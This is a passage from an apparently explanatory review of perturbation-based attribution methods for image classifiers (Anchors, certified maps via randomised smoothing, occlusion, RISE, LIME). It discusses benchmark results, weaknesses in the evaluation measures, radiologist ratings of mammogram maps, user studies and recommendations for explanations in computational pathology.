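Rules can also use the fields of a patient record. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) gives a rule for a predicted death with one condition, "M Best = 1b". Its coverage is 0.22 and its precision is 0.96, so the model predicted death for about 96% of the perturbed records with that value, which doesn't mean that 96% of such patients die. If the program changes fields independently, some perturbed records may also describe impossible patients.

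For images, ReX describes rules that must hold whatever the other pixels contain as much less intuitive than sets tested against one fill. But Anchors would probably show that the ladybug set is fragile, because it tests the set with many other parts of the image visible. The guarantee from Anchors is still an average over one distribution around one input. At a precision of 0.95, up to one in twenty perturbed inputs gets a different label, and the rule doesn't identify which ones or show how the classifier reaches its decision.

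### Certified attribution maps

Anani and colleagues tested the stability of attribution maps with randomised smoothing, a technique that first served to protect classifiers against tiny changes to an image. With their default settings, the program certifies parts of a map as follows:

1. It makes 100 copies of the image and adds random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.15 to every pixel value.
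2. It computes an attribution map for each copy and labels the top *K*% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. For each pixel, it counts how many maps give it each label.
4. It certifies a label if a statistical test shows, with 99.9% confidence, that noisy copies give the pixel that label more than 75% of the time. Otherwise it abstains.

For a single pixel, the test requires at least 89 matching labels out of 100, and more if it corrects for testing thousands of pixels. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% left no pixels certified for any method. This is unavoidable with 100 copies, because a label with a true share of 95% would still appear in all 100 of them 0.6% of the time, which is more than the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence allows.

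The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the share of copies that give a pixel a certain label can't change much. If that share starts above a threshold τ, it stays above one half for every change smaller than

radius = σ × (the point below which a share τ of a standard normal distribution lies)

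For τ = 0.75 that point is 0.674, so the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. The guarantee applies to the majority label over noisy copies, not to the map of the original image. The program might abstain on a slightly different image, but the opposite label can't become the majority.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each one by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one step on the usual 256-step scale. Turning one 16 by 16 patch from mid-grey to black is a change of 13.9. The certificate therefore covers invisible changes like the first, but not an occlusion step that blacks out one patch.

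Among maps computed on the input pixels of 100 photographs, those from RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by those from LRP. Most methods that pass gradients back to the input had almost none. Occlusion had fewer than RISE, and Anani and colleagues attribute the difference to RISE's random masks. RISE's coarse 6 by 6 grid may also have helped, since coarse maps were generally more stable. Certifying one RISE map takes 600,000 runs of the classifier, 6,000 for each of 100 noisy copies. The study did not include LIME or KernelSHAP, although the procedure works with any attribution method.

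Anani and colleagues tested whether certified pixels were in the right place by joining four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. They measured how many of the pixels certified as important lay in the photograph of the class being explained. When only the top 10% of pixels counted as important, nearly all the certified pixels for RISE, LRP and occlusion were in the right photograph.

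A stable map can still be wrong. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation at the last layer of convolutional networks, the maps had some of the highest shares of certified pixels but located the right photograph no better than chance. They were almost constant grid patterns, which noise hardly changed. The certificate is still valid for such a map, because it only guarantees that the labels stay the same under small changes to that one image, not that the pixels labelled "important" affect the classifier's output.

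## What tests and user studies have found

Researchers usually compare attribution methods using automated measures, such as how fast the classifier's score falls when the top-ranked pixels are removed. Two recent benchmarks include LIME and at least one perturbation attribution. Neither finds a method that is best on every measure, and both find serious faults in the measures. Only user studies can show whether attribution maps are useful to people.

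### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used eight networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer transformer designs, some of which also use convolutions. Their measures include:

- the pointing game, which is the share of images where the map's highest point falls inside a box around the object
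- the faithfulness estimate, which is the correlation between the attribution of a group of pixels and the drop in score when the program hides them
- max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map after slight changes to the image

Higher values are better for the pointing game and the faithfulness estimate, and lower values are better for max-sensitivity. The table includes Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, for comparison.

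| Measure | Network | Occlusion | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Pointing game | ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Pointing game | average of all eight | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness estimate | ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness estimate | ViT-B/16 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
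| Faithfulness estimate | average of all eight | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Max-sensitivity | ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 0.27 |
| Max-sensitivity | ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Max-sensitivity | average of all eight | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.78 | 0.75 |

Among the three methods that hide regions, LIME located objects best on average, but it was the least stable and had the lowest faithfulness estimate. RISE was the most stable. The paper's statistical tests have only eight data points, one per network, so they can confirm only large differences. For these three methods and measures, the only difference they confirm is that RISE is more stable than LIME.

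RISE's stability may come partly from its flat maps, since a nearly uniform map has little room to change. RISE includes the average score in every region's value, and its maps were the most even in the benchmark. Attention rollout, which traces attention through a transformer, was even more stable on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09. But its maps were also very even, and they located objects hardly better than a random point would.

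The pointing game is an easy test because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point falls inside them about 61% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much of the attribution from Grad-CAM and several gradient methods lay inside the object's exact outline, which covers only 18% of the image on average. Grad-CAM had perfect pointing scores on three networks, but only 51% to 60% of its attribution on those networks was inside the outline. The stricter test left out occlusion, RISE and LIME, which take more computing time. Their pointing scores alone don't show how precisely they trace an object.

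The program replaced every attribution with its absolute value before scoring a map, which may also have put LIME and occlusion at a disadvantage. A region that counts strongly against the class then looks like strong evidence for it. This step doesn't affect RISE values computed from probabilities, because they are never negative.

Another measure, faithfulness correlation, hides 20 sets of 224 pixels in each image and correlates each set's attribution with the drop in score. The averages for all methods and networks were between −0.07 and 0.09. If attributions and score drops were unrelated, a correlation based on 20 pairs would typically differ from zero by about 1/√19 = 0.23, and the values for individual images varied by nearly the same amount, 0.22 to 0.25. With these settings, the measure therefore contains little besides noise, probably because hiding 224 of 50,176 pixels hardly affects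 the classifier.

The ranking of methods also changed from network to network. The rank correlation between two networks' pointing results averaged 0.35, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and one of the newest designs. LIME's pointing score varied less across networks (0.80 to 0.94) than those of occlusion (0.66 to 0.96) and RISE (0.68 to 0.92). The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so their design may not explain all of these differences. Even so, a ranking from ResNet-50 alone is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a vision transformer.

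### Aerial images and unreliable measures

The aerial image in which a black patch raised the score for "agricultural land" comes from a comparison by Klotz and colleagues. They used ten measures to evaluate five explanation methods, including occlusion and LIME, on three collections of aerial and satellite images. The networks were ResNets, and an image could have several correct labels, such as farmland and forest.

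The measures were also tested by adding noise to the images or to the networks' weights. A reliable measure should give similar results after slight noise that leaves the label unchanged, and different results after noise that changes the label. The last column of the table shows how well each measure met these requirements, where 1 is perfect. The other columns are averages over the three collections. Higher is better in every column.

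| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | Grad-CAM | Random map | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Score lost as top segments disappear | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Average stability under noise | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Worst-case stability under noise | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Top pixels inside the class's outline | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

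Occlusion had a higher faithfulness estimate than LIME on all three collections, but the two tied when the program hid whole segments, so it is hard to say which was more faithful. The outline measure hardly distinguished any method from a random map. The random map scored highest on average stability, although it contains no information about the classifier. The stability measures were the most reliable, but Klotz and colleagues caution that reliability does not imply validity.

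One proposed explanation for LIME's difficulties is that farmland or forest can fill most of a scene, so the classifier keeps its label until nearly all of it is masked. Most of LIME's masked images then get similar scores, and the surrogate has little variation from which to estimate its coefficients.

The settings may also have favoured occlusion. Its 50-pixel-wide window covered 17% of a 120-by-120-pixel image, the size used in two of the collections. LIME divided each image into 15 superpixels, each covering about 7%. Hiding a larger area is more likely to remove enough farmland to change the score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

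Computing times also depend on the settings. In this study, LIME took 28.6 seconds per image and occlusion took 2.0. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, LIME took 1.5 seconds, RISE 0.7 and occlusion 11.0. Neither study shows that one family is generally faster.

### How a measure can favour one family

Deletion tests hide pixels much as occlusion does. If both use the same regions and fill, the first step of the test hides one region and records the drop in score, which is that region's occlusion value. Occlusion ranks the region with the largest drop first, so no other ranking can do better at this step. Other rankings can do better later, when several regions are hidden, because occlusion doesn't measure their joint effect.

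A wrong explanation can also look right when the explanation method and the test use the same fill. Suppose a black patch over the edge of a scan lowers the "tumor" score by 0.3 only because the image now looks unusual, while a patch over the tumor lowers it by 0.2. Occlusion then ranks the edge first. A deletion test with the same black fill covers the edge first, and the larger drop improves the explanation's test result. LIME and RISE can benefit in the same way. A test with a different fill could expose the error, although a legitimate difference between the two fills could also worsen the test result.

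An explanation's score depends on the fill, the values that replace removed pixels, even when the map stays the same. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, compared 14 measures on nine explanation methods, including RISE, and found that scores changed significantly depending on whether the fill was black, white or random. Readers can't compare deletion results from two papers without knowing which fill each used.

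The order of removal has an effect too. Klotz and colleagues tried four versions of the test that hides whole segments, on satellite images with ten colour and infrared bands:

| Fill | Hidden first | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| mean value | least relevant segments | 0.75 |
| mean value | most relevant segments | 0.64 |
| black | most relevant segments | 0.61 |
| uniform random value | most relevant segments | 0.58 |

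Changing the order in which pixels were removed made more difference than changing what replaced them. When farmland covers most of a scene, removing the most relevant parts first still leaves plenty of farmland in view, so even a good map appears to have highlighted nothing important. In one image, the classifier still gave "agricultural land" a score of 0.98 after the most relevant 10% of pixels were removed.

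SRG subtracts the area for one order from the area for the other, which cancels much of the fill's overall effect on the score. An explanation made with the same fill as the test still has an advantage, because both areas come from images with that fill.

Scoring a map by its overlap with a doctor's outline avoids having to choose a fill for removed pixels, but it rewards maps for looking plausible rather than for reflecting what the classifier used. If the classifier relies on a scanner mark, a map that correctly highlights the mark gets a low score. A map that always highlights the centre of the scan may score well without using the classifier at all. Stassin and colleagues included such a centred spot among their test maps, along with an edge detector and random values, to check whether measures rank uninformative maps low. Overlap also can't separate good maps from bad ones when the outlined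 region fills the whole image, as forest might, because every map's top pixels then fall inside it.

### Mammograms and two radiologists

Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan found similar problems in 2022. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, they trained a small convolutional network to classify mammograms as benign or malignant, and it got 54 of 56 test images right. They then explained its predictions with LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP.

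For each image, one study compared the pixels in LIME's top six superpixels with the same number of top pixels from the RISE and SHAP maps. LIME and RISE shared 28% of these pixels on average, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. Only 9% were in all three sets.

The paper calls this agreement extremely low but doesn't report how much to expect by chance. If the six superpixels cover a tenth of the image, two random maps share 10% of their top pixels on average, so 28% is well above chance. If they cover a quarter, random maps share 25%, so the three methods agree barely more than random maps would.

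The three methods highlighted the background as important on the same images, usually those with an irregular breast shape. Rafferty and colleagues attribute this to the explanation methods because the network was accurate, but acknowledge that this is an assumption. An accurate network can still use the background. Replacing the background with a different fill and checking whether the network's score changes would test this more directly.

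Two radiologists then rated the maps for five benign and five malignant images. A score of 0 meant that the map completely differed from their own opinion of the important areas, and 3 meant complete agreement. No map received a 3. The averages were:

| | LIME | RISE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Second radiologist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The paper concludes that RISE did best, but only the first radiologist's scores support this. The second gave RISE and LIME the same average score and preferred SHAP. Both radiologists' low scores show that the maps rarely matched clinical judgement, but not whether the maps misrepresented the network.

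### Experiments with people

Rating a map is different from using it. A map might help someone predict the classifier's output, notice its errors or discover that it relies on a spurious cue, but a map that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another.

In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could discover a spurious cue. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations.

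| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. Snow is also easy to recognise and fills much of the picture. A small scanner mark is harder to spot, and a superpixel may merge it with its surroundings, as happened with the identification codes on scanned documents. The result supports using LIME to find large, familiar cues, but is weaker evidence that it can find subtle ones in medical images.

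In a later study of a different task, people classified images by eye with and without explanations from LIME and SHAP (Knapič and colleagues, 2021, cited by Rafferty and colleagues). The explanations made no statistically significant difference to how long people took or how many mistakes they made.

The two results are compatible, because a map can show that a classifier relies on snow without helping anyone recognise a disease. The null result also doesn't prove that the maps have no effect, since a small study can miss a useful effect. If people caught 70% of a classifier's errors without maps and 80% with them, a study would need about 290 judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person made several judgements.

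In a fair user study, the control group sees the same image, prediction and confidence as the other group, but not the map. If the control group sees only the image, any improvement in the other group may come from the prediction. A study of whether maps help people spot a spurious cue also needs classifiers that don't use the cue, to check whether the maps make people suspect a fault where there is none.

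Automatic measures can't replace such experiments. Nishankar and colleagues describe their scores as proxies for human interpretability and did not ask anyone to assess the maps. A method could improve its deletion score without changing any decision a doctor makes.

### What the pathology recommendations ask for

Computational pathology uses software to analyse digital images of tissue slides. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), researchers and pathologists review over 100 studies and recommend checks for each explanation method. They consider explanations helpful for trust but not always necessary. They also cite a panel of 37 experts that rated a tool's performance and ability to generalise as essential, but explainability only as recommended.

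The table compares their main checks for LIME, occlusion and RISE with the available evidence.

| Check | Recommended for | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the explanation and compare the rankings | LIME | strong, because rankings can change considerably between runs |
| Use meaningful tissue regions and report the settings | LIME | strong, although the best regions depend on the images |
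| Try several mask sizes | occlusion | strong, because size affects which evidence a mask can remove |
| Report the number, size and spacing of masks | RISE | strong, because they determine the noise and the level of detail |
| Avoid black or plain fills | LIME, occlusion | good, but realistic fills cause errors of their own |
| Run insertion and deletion tests | LIME, occlusion | partial, because the results depend on the fill |
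| Compare the map with another method | RISE | partial, because methods can share an error or differ for good reasons |
| Compare the map with expert outlines | LIME, RISE | weak as a test of faithfulness |
| Check consistency across hospitals, scanners and stains | occlusion | plausible, but few studies have tested it |

For occlusion, Innani and colleagues suggest blurring the hidden tissue, filling it with neighbouring tissue or varying the colour of the stain. These changes avoid the unnatural look of a black square, but they test different things. If a tumor extends beyond the hidden patch, filling the patch with neighbouring tissue may replace tumor with more tumor, and the score will hardly change. Changing the stain leaves the shapes of the cells visible, so a small drop in the score shows only that the classifier tolerates the new colour. Reporting results for two or more fills would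 show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of fill.

The recommendations are to use occlusion and RISE to test whether a region influences the prediction, with the caveat that the answer applies to a specified way of changing the image. With that caveat, occlusion is a sound test because it measures the effect directly. RISE results need more careful interpretation because the method gives even an irrelevant region the average score. The recommendations list LIME among the methods for locating what the model focused on, although LIME also changes the image and records the response.

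Innani and colleagues also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method and describing any disagreement. They regard agreement as stronger evidence and disagreement as a reason for a pathologist to review the case. This helps find cases to examine, but methods can disagree without either being wrong, as occlusion and LIME did for the OR classifier.

A map that changes when a slide is scanned on another hospital's scanner is also ambiguous. The explanation may be unstable, or the classifier may be using different evidence in the new image. Hiding the same tissue in both scans and comparing the drops in the classifier's score can help distinguish these cases.

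Computing time limits how many of these checks a laboratory can run. A tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, so software divides it into small tiles. With 4,000 masks per tile, RISE needs 4 million classifier runs for 1,000 tiles. Innani and colleagues therefore consider occlusion feasible only for selected tiles, and suggest processing tiles in batches to save time.

The checks for LIME do not include the surrogate's R² on new masks, even though a surrogate can return the same coefficients every time and still fit the classifier badly.
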